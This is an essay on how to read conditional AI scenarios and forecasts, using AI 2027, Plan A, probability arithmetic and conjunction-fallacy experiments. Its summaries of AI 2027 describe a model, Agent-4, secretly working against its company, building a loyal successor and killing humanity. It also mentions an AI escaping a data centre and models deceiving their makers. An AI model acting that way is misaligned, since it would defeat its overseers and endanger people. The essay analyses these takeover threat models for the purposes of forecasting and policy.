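# Conditional scenarios and unconditional forecasts in writing about transformative AI

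## Scenarios, forecasts and the conditions attached to them

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. People who try to foresee it have few past cases to go on, so many of them write scenarios instead. These stories start from the present and move forward a few months at a time, with dates, chip counts and invented company names, until AI has remade the economy or caused a catastrophe. Nearly all of them hold only if some disputed assumptions are true, so a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to judge how likely those assumptions are.

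A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, whether or not its author thinks it is the most likely. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event, taking every possible circumstance into account. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that a stated condition holds. A condition is any assumption that a scenario or forecast depends on, including unstated ones.

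A commuter with a nine o'clock meeting might say, "If the 8:10 train runs, I have a 95% chance of being on time." This is a conditional forecast. If the drivers may go on strike, her unconditional forecast has to be lower, say 80%, because it also covers the mornings with no train. A story in which she catches the 8:10, finds a window seat and walks in at 8:50 with a coffee is a scenario. It carries no probability, and if someone worked one out, details like the seat and the coffee would make it tiny. She can accept both forecasts and the scenario without contradicting herself. If the drivers do strike, the 95% forecast was not wrong, because it was never tested.

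Most forecasts about AI concern dates. A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone, and the honest form of a timeline is a spread of probability over many years. Here is an invented one, as a forecaster might have written it at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance the milestone arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
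| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8% | 75% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 25% | – |

The modal, or most likely, year is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2029. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could be delayed by years or decades, or never arrive. The forecaster also sees an 80% chance that it arrives in a year other than 2027 or not at all. The same person can therefore set a story in 2027 and tell a friend "probably not before 2029", because both are consistent with the same table.

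### What authors claim for their stories

AI scenarios look similar, but their writers make very different claims about them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its authors' best guess as a story. In July 2026, the nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. The investment research firm Citrini Research presented its February 2026 memo, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", as a thought exercise about how successful AI might hurt the economy. In a report on power-seeking AI that contains almost no story, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out numbered premises that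 end in catastrophe, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

How a piece of writing about the future can fail depends on what it claims. Plan A fails if governments could follow it and it still would not work, but not merely because the US and Chinese governments ignore it. A thought exercise fails if its mechanism makes no economic sense. Carlsmith's argument fails if a premise is false or a probability is badly wrong. Only a best guess about the future can fail simply because events turn out differently. Plan A also includes a conditional forecast, which dates superintelligence to 2030 if the two governments do not act. If they do not act, readers can check that date against what happens.

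### AI 2027: the story and its label

AI 2027 appeared on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that proved fairly accurate. AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but speed up its research on algorithms by 50% by early 2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. OpenBrain then uses its AIs to build better ones, reaching a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.

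By then the safety team has found signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to choose whether to continue or slow down. The story has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a design whose reasoning humans can read. It ends up with a superintelligence that obeys, and the committee holds enormous power.

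On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "our best guess" and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also say that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then the slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises and shows a more hopeful way things could go. In a footnote, they say they hope the events they depict never happen, which rules out reading the scenario as a mix of prediction and advice meant to make it come true.

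Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster and one of the five authors, explained this compromise in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large points, such as the timeline, misalignment and government involvement, but it had to fill in the details. Lifland recalled, for instance, that the particular goals the AIs end up with had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and no other specific guess would have been much more likely.

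Lifland also described a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. Suppose a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The author leaves it out every month because it probably will not happen that month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A scenario made only of likely steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole, and oddly uneventful. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

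Kokotajlo and colleagues are also much less confident about the later parts of their scenario. They say in an appendix that, up to the end of 2026, they mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For the period from automated research engineering to AI that beats humans at everything, they give roughly their median guess and add that progress could be about five times slower or faster. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project places the drop in confidence slightly later. The group starts its tabletop exercise at the scenario's April 2027 because that is the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction", after which governments start to consider extreme moves.

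When drafting began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what human experts do in every field, was 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out. The team still kept 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post presenting the scenario, co-author Scott Alexander gave two reasons: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and "it would be annoying to change". On whether the team really thought things would move this fast, Alexander answered "Sort of no", and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one with about a 20% chance that events go at least as quickly. This is consistent with 2027 being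 the most likely year. In the invented table above, 2027 is the likeliest single year, but only 30% of the probability falls at or before it.

AI 2027 is part forecast and part conditional scenario. Its first sentence plainly predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The date is a modal year, meaning the single year judged most likely. The race ending is the branch its authors thought more likely. The slowdown ending is explicitly conditional, and Lifland described it to Filan as what success would look like, supposing success happens. The authors had tried to write a good ending that would hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they could not find one that seemed realistic. Many of the details are included because a story needs them.

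Many readers missed the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. When Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the headline read "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Critics found it disingenuous to build a public warning on the modal year when the authors' medians were later, and some complained that the charts, footnotes and long supplements made guesswork look like an academic finding. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, states that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the scenario "is actually expecting things to go as fast as depicted".

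The AI Futures Project team reply that they never claimed to know the year. In the scenario's original first footnote, they wrote that their median date was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed "something like our mode". On November 22, 2025, they moved the point to the front page, in a note that begins by saying they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built". They accused several newspapers of inventing a confidence they never had, but conceded that they had not reported their old medians "very prominently".

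That concession seems about right. The medians were not concealed, since they were in the first footnote and in Alexander's post, but the charge of bad labelling holds. The year is in the title, the web address and more than a dozen chapter headings, while the later medians, which readers need to interpret that year, were in a footnote, and most people do not read footnotes. The preface to the printable edition warns that "much of this is guesswork" but omits the later medians.

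### Stated, silent and built-in conditions

Even a well-labelled scenario depends on conditions, some of which are easier to see than others. Stated premises are the easiest. Carlsmith numbers them, and AI 2027 has some too. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 when they estimate how fast AI improves after it. They add that a later arrival would also mean slower progress afterwards, because difficulty in reaching that point suggests difficulty beyond it. Moving every date in the story two years later would therefore not be enough, since by their reasoning the later version should also take longer from start to finish. They also state that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", alignment being the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

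Unstated background assumptions are harder to spot. AI 2027, for example, assumes there will be no pandemic simply by not including one. The AI Futures Project states this assumption in a technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, which gives dates for the superhuman coder assuming no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Someone who reads only the story won't see that list. Any of these events would most likely push the date later, so leaving them out biases the story towards earlier dates. The assumption of no slowdown deserves the most suspicion, since the scenario's authors hope that warnings like theirs will lead people to slow down.

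Political assumptions are especially easy to leave unsaid. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A noted that the plan seems to need political leaders who, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, as people in AI safety tend to. The commenter also asked why no branch has the US government take over the AI companies, given how popular that might be. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that leaders will see AI that way by 2028 should take that into account before asking how likely the rest of the plan is. Neither of the commenter's points shows that the plan is wrong.

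The remaining conditions are built into models, where they look like technical choices. The date given for the superhuman coder depends on time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite measurements by the research organisation METR in which the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 on. They estimate that if the trend keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AIs will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person years. The date therefore assumes that the trend continues, that it keeps accelerating, and that a horizon of years is enough to make an AI a superhuman coder. They say they are very unsure of the last assumption.

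The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's next model also used METR's time horizons to predict the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A reader who doubts that success at measured tasks carries over to real engineering will doubt that date too, however careful the other calculations are. Refuting the model would not necessarily refute the scenario, however. Lifland told Filan that the computing figures went more or less straight from the supplement into the scenario, whereas the timeline model came late and mostly served to explain reasoning the team already had.

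Because models leave things out, the AI Futures Project distinguishes a model's output from an all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's final view after adjusting for the omissions. The adjustment can make the forecast later or earlier. In January 2026, Lifland's final median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. The final median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

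## From a conditional claim to an overall probability

An all-things-considered forecast also has to cover the futures in which a scenario's conditions fail. The arithmetic for this is the law of total probability. Call the condition A and the outcome B, and write P(B|A) for the probability of B given A. Then:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)

The commuter's two forecasts of arriving on time, 95% if the 8:10 runs and 80% overall, are consistent if she thinks the train has an 84% chance of running and a strike would certainly make her late (0.95 × 0.84 + 0 × 0.16 ≈ 0.80). If a neighbour offers her a lift on strike days that gets her there on time half the time, her overall chance rises to about 88%, although the train's chance of running and her 95% forecast stay the same.

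The formula needs P(B|A), P(A) and P(B|not A). A scenario gives the reader at most the first, and often not even that, because a story that follows a single route from A to B shows that B could follow but not how likely it is. The reader has to supply the probability of the condition and the probability of the outcome without it. The latter is easy to forget because a story set in a world where A holds contains nothing about worlds where it doesn't. A reader who only multiplies P(B|A) by P(A) is assuming that B can't happen without A.

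Even a reader who knows nothing about the other branch can put limits on the answer. P(B|not A) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting each extreme into the formula gives:

P(B|A) × P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(B|A) × P(A) + 1 − P(A)

The highest and lowest overall probabilities consistent with a conditional forecast differ by 1 − P(A), so estimating P(B|A) more carefully does not narrow the range. The range is ten percentage points wide if the condition is 90% likely and ninety points wide if it is 10% likely.

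### Plan A's premise and its probabilities

Plan A depends on a generous assumption about America. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. Kokotajlo made a similar distinction in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026. He said that, by default, readers should take everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted those recommendations.

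As he recalled, the authors' estimates of the chance that governments will follow Plan A "or something like it" range from about 5% to 20%. He put the risk of total catastrophe if governments do follow it at "something like 15%", adding that different people have different answers.

If P(A) is 10% and P(B|A) is 15%, the lower bound on the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5%. The upper bound assumes that catastrophe is certain in the other 90% of cases, which brings the total to 91.5%. The bounds stay far apart at either end of the authors' range for P(A). If P(A) is 5%, they are 0.75% and 95.75%, and if it is 20%, they are 3% and 83%. Someone who hears that Plan A carries a 15% risk of catastrophe therefore learns almost nothing about the overall risk.

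Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. If that held for every future without Plan A, the overall risk would be at least 46.5%. Two of his other answers in the interview are consistent because only the first assumes Plan A. Asked whether people will solve alignment given enough time, he said "Yes, probably", if they do Plan A really well, which he considers unlikely. His overall view, which covers futures with and without Plan A, was that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

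A written supplement to Plan A divides up the other branch. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer from a Japanese consultancy, reports the supplement's figures, which differ a little from Kokotajlo's recollection. Five authors put the probability of Plan A at 3–15%. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, which leaves a 28% chance of takeover. The table below combines Lifland's outcome estimates with the midpoint of the five authors' range for each plan. The total is only an illustration, and none of the authors has endorsed it.

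| What the US does | Chance it happens (midpoint) | Chance of AI takeover if it does | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, a verified slowdown with China | 9% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Sabotages China's AI programme | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Slows its own companies by regulation | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1% |
| Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
| Races at nearly full speed | 37.5% | 75% | 28.1% |
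| Anything else, including a complete halt | 10.5% | not given | 0–10.5% |

The contributions add up to between 54.5% and 65%. Most of that comes from the race. Plan A has little effect on the total, which would fall by only 2.5 percentage points if Lifland thought the plan perfectly safe. The range is narrow because nearly every branch has an estimate, and its accuracy depends on those guesses. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that Plan A is better than the alternatives he scored. The outcome estimates are also conditional on each plan starting in early 2029, so they don't cover a world in which AI takes off before then.

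The words "or something like it" create a further difficulty, because a wider condition is more likely to come true but the 15% may no longer apply to it. Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China, a real slowdown of the companies and full transparency of AI research are each unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. A deal without transparency might count as "something like" Plan A. In roughly two of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, as Kokotajlo recalls, players tried a cruder deal of that kind, limiting computing power without seeing how companies used it. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. It's worth checking that two of an author's numbers refer to the same condition before multiplying them.

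### What a silent condition does to a headline

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The condition about a slowdown appears in brackets in the text but not in the post's headline.

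Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. She thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody does, in which case the milestone has only a 5% chance of arriving in time. Her overall forecast is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 43.5%. "Probably by the end of 2027" is therefore an accurate summary of her view only if it includes the condition that nobody deliberately slows down, even though dropping the condition doesn't change what she thinks about the technology.

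If she thought a slowdown only 5% likely, her overall forecast would be about 57%, and dropping the clause would do little harm. So a reader should first ask how likely a condition like this one is to fail. Here, as with AI 2027, the forecasters want it to fail, since the same post calls for an industry-wide pause.

### Seeing a condition and bringing it about

P(B|A) is the probability of B in the worlds where A turns out to be true. A government choosing a policy needs to know the probability of B if it makes A true. Statisticians often write this as P(B|do(A)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. B can be more likely in the worlds where A is true even if making A true would reduce the chance of B. For example, patients on a powerful heart drug die more often than people who have never taken it, because doctors prescribe it to people with bad hearts, but taking a patient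 off the drug could increase that patient's risk of death.

The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, which contain both kinds of condition. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research, and the players do what they think their characters would do. In a fair number of these games the US and China agree to shut AI down, usually after some shock such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and usually too late. Someone who tallied the results would find that shutdown deals are correlated with disaster. In about ten other games the organisers announced at the start that both governments already wanted a deal like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, although some still ended badly.

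In the first set of games, the deal was a response to trouble that had already started. In the second, the organisers imposed the deal themselves, which is much closer to what a policy adviser wants to know about. The games are still weak evidence that Plan A would work, because ten games is a small sample and the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

Invented numbers can again illustrate the size of the error. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years, and governments are far more likely to sign a treaty after one.

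| | Serious accident (20% chance) | No serious accident (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they sign | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 50% | 10% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both columns, but most worlds with a treaty have had an accident. Catastrophe follows in 25% of the worlds where governments sign and 12% of those where they don't. An observer who saw only these two figures would conclude that the treaty doubles the risk. The risk would be 10% if governments signed in every world and 18% if they refused in every world.

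Conditional prediction markets have this problem. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a version meant for decisions, in which the organisers open one market for each option, choose an option after looking at the prices, and cancel all the trades in the other markets. A trader in the "treaty" market therefore wins or loses money only if governments sign, so she should price the contract for the worlds in which they do, including any accidents in them. With well-informed traders, the markets in this example would settle at 25% and 12%, and a minister who followed them would reject a treaty that cuts the risk nearly in half.

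Cancelling trades also creates a motive to cheat. A trader with valuable information about one option can profit from it only if the decision-maker picks that option, so she may push for it even when another is better. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets even a neutral, fully informed trader can gain by getting a worse option chosen. The same paper cites work by Yiling Chen on decision rules that leave part of the choice to chance. Randomising breaks the link between the choice and whatever prompted it. Businesses run randomised trials for this reason when they can't infer an action's effect from past correlations, as *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) explains. But governments won't use such rules for a decision like whether to sign a treaty with China.

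For a policy scenario, then, the reader has to work out which kind of condition each number belongs to. The 15% risk under Plan A is an estimate of what would happen if governments carried it out, and the 5–20% is the chance that they will. Multiplying the two, as the bounds above do, is valid only if the worlds where governments follow Plan A are typical of the worlds where they could. They probably aren't. Those governments might be unusually competent, which would suggest a risk below 15%, or they might have had an unusually bad scare, which would suggest a higher one.

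### Writers who stated their conditions

Several writers on AI risk stated their conditions explicitly years before AI 2027. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put her main condition in the title of a 2022 essay, "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". The essay makes three assumptions. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that training a model on many kinds of task, with humans rating its work, is enough to produce transformative AI. The third is that companies rely on simple safety methods, mostly training away the bad behaviour they notice. A reader who expects better safety methods by the time transformative AI arrives can accept Cotra's whole argument and still think takeover unlikely.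 Cotra wrote the essay partly to encourage people to develop those methods.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He borrowed Magma, an imaginary AI company from Cotra's essay, and asked what it should do if it were about to build such a system. A nearcaster doesn't have to guess the politics and technology of 2045, and can discuss particular training methods and particular rivals. But the assumption may well be false. Nearcasts also go out of date. Those written before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, for example, assume a world without it.

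The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a conditional claim about superintelligence. The full claim adds the condition that the builders use something like present techniques and understanding. Suppose a reader thinks the claim is 95% likely to be right, but gives only a 40% chance that anyone will build superintelligence that way. That route then contributes 38 percentage points to her estimate of the probability of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, and they argue for the conditional in the hope that no one will build it.

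None of these works gets the missing probabilities from other people. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, tried to do so from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the method. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. Some of those estimates were conditional on an event higher up the tree of events.

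The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and said how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't. The law of total probability constrains these answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%, and would raise it to 8% after an event she considers 10% likely. Her forecast must then fall to about 1.3% if the event doesn't happen, because the two forecasts, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen, must average 2%.

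McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a forecaster's view, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

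These ratios come from only eight people, and they measure how much those people expect to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do until the first questions settle in 2030. The method also took a lot of work, which included conducting more than twenty interviews and writing 75 questions. In August 2024, the institute published a small part of the tree on the forecasting site Metaculus, in the series *Conditional Trees* (2024). Anyone can forecast extinction, the four most informative earlier events, and extinction conditional on each of those events. The series closes in July 2100.

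Scenario writers have since become more explicit too. In July 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which presents five scenarios without predicting any single outcome. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one actor dominates. Each has its own section of assumptions and two possible endings. Plan A also has a supplement on its assumptions, although Kokotajlo admits that the plan could have been clearer about which parts are recommendations.

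### Agreeing on the conditional and disagreeing on the rest

Two readers of a scenario in which AI companies race and lose control of their systems might agree that a race would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the risk without a race would be 2%. If one thinks a race is 80% likely and the other 10%, the first puts the overall risk at 40.4% and the second at 6.8%. Debating whether AI systems will deceive their makers would not bring these estimates closer, because the readers already agree about that and disagree about what companies and governments will do.

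*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests finding such a disagreement by putting your own probabilities into the structure of another person's argument and seeing what overall probability results. In practice people often disagree about the structure too. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups would change their minds over fairly different events. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm and were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments. Agreeing on the probability of one shared condition would not have been enough to resolve the two groups' disagreement.

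A reader who thinks a scenario's premise is very unlikely can still learn from the scenario. If the premise later starts to look likely, she already has an estimate of what follows and only has to change P(A). Some of the reasoning may not depend on the premise at all. Designing Plan A meant asking whether a secret project with about 1% of the world's AI computing power could reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo answers that if a project that small could do it in two years, the big companies, with far more computing power, could do it in a few months. Someone who is sure that Washington and Beijing will never sign an agreement can still use that argument. If she rejects treaties because of what a few people with smuggled chips might do, she has reason to worry much more about the companies.

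## Why detailed scenarios are read as predictions

A reader can doubt a scenario's premise and still come away half convinced, because a story often seems likelier the more detail its author puts in. Its probability goes the other way. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

because P(B|A) is at most 1. Statisticians call this the conjunction rule. Adding B to a story leaves the probability unchanged if B was certain to follow from A, and lowers it in every other case. In the race ending of AI 2027, for example, a committee votes 6–4 to continue. A vote to continue by any margin must be at least as likely as a 6–4 vote to continue, since it also covers 7–3, 8–2 and 10–0. But the exact score makes the meeting easier to picture, and so easier to believe in.

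### Experiments on detail and imagination

People often get this rule backwards. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second answer. When another group chose which of the two to bet on for $10, 56% still got it wrong. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% got it wrong.

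The Linda problem relies on a stereotype, but scenarios rely mostly on causal links, which another problem in the same paper tests. Of 115 students, 58% thought that Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the detail about age instead described Mr G., an unrelated man in the same survey, the share of wrong answers fell to 29%. The age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

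Tversky and Kahneman also studied forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Half the students saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the outcome with a cause. In July they did the same with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the geometric mean estimates.

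| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption drops 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops 30%: 0.36% |

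One group of professionals thought an invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was more than three times as likely as the other group thought a suspension of relations was. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the second group can't have taken "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion", because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with.

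The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The students who read only about a flood may have forgotten that California has earthquakes. In that case the longer version gave the other students a useful reminder, and the first group's estimate of 2.2% was too low. Or the mention of an earthquake may have led the second group to overestimate the probability. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating a probability.

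Their explanation of why causes are so persuasive applies directly to conditional forecasts. Someone judging the probability that Soviet troops invade Poland (A) and relations break down (B) will find it more natural to ask how likely a breakdown would be if the troops invaded. That probability, P(B|A), is higher than P(A and B), so it pulls the estimate up. A reader who finishes a scenario thinking "yes, that would follow" can easily make the same mistake, since she has just spent an hour thinking about P(B|A) without considering P(A).

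Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Splitting an event into its parts also raises estimates. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, which makes 73% for exactly the same event. A writer who lists six separate routes to an AI catastrophe should therefore expect readers to arrive at a higher total than if she had asked them for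 one number. (Breaking an event into stages that must all happen can have the opposite effect and make it look too unlikely.)

Detailed scenarios can also inflate experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through branching scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who had the better forecasting records. They were good at seeing how each scenario might come true, so they judged each one more likely.

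Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer errors when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted a description than when asked for a percentage. A reader of scenarios can easily do the same by imagining a hundred ways the next few years could go. She counts those in which the first step happens, then counts how many of those also include the second, which can't be more than the first count.

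### The story and the class of futures it stands for

The conjunction rule also makes it easy to dismiss any scenario. The exact events of AI 2027, down to the vote and the month, have a probability close to zero. So does every other story told in that much detail, including whichever one turns out to be true, so the low probability is not a criticism of AI 2027 in particular.

A reader should instead weigh the whole class of futures that share the features the story's conclusion depends on. This class can be likely even if each future in it is very unlikely. For example, if a thousand mutually exclusive futures each have a 0.02% chance, there is a 20% chance that one of them will happen.

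A reader can find the class of scenarios a story represents by asking which details could change without changing the ending. In the race ending, OpenBrain could have another name, the vote could go 9–1, and the AIs could use something other than biological weapons. But the leaders must still decide to continue after seeing evidence against their own AI, and the AI must still be able to hide what it is doing. These are the story's conditions, and each still lowers the probability of the whole class.

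How broadly to define the class of outcomes a scenario represents is partly a matter of judgment, which both authors and critics can abuse. An author facing criticism can broaden the class until almost nothing could count against it ("AI will cause serious trouble"), and a critic can hold the author to every date. Saying in advance which details matter makes both harder, and the scenario's label is the obvious place to do it.

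### The Citrini memo

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah and published on February 22, 2026, has an unusually clear label. Its short preface includes the words "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The stated aim is to model a possibility that few people had explored, so that readers would be better prepared for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but very bad outcomes. The preface includes no estimate of how unlikely they are. The rest of the text is a memo dated June 30, 2028, that describes a disaster in the past tense.

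The disaster starts in late 2025, when AI coding tools improve sharply. By the summer of 2026, big companies are telling their software suppliers that they could build the software in-house, and one supplier keeps its contract only by cutting its price 30%. Companies lay off office workers, profits rise, and the S&P 500 nears 8,000 in October 2026. But software firms charge their customers per employee, so they lose revenue when those customers lay people off. They respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

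In early 2027, AI agents start shopping on people's behalf. They compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and switch freely between apps, which ruins businesses that depended on customers being tired or lazy. The food delivery company DoorDash loses its margins to dozens of cheap rivals. The agents then start avoiding card fees, and the shares of Mastercard and American Express fall.

Meanwhile the people who lost office jobs take worse ones and push down wages in those jobs too. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Office workers had accounted for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so sales fall across the economy, and struggling companies buy more AI to save money. The memo calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake", and uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches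 consumers.

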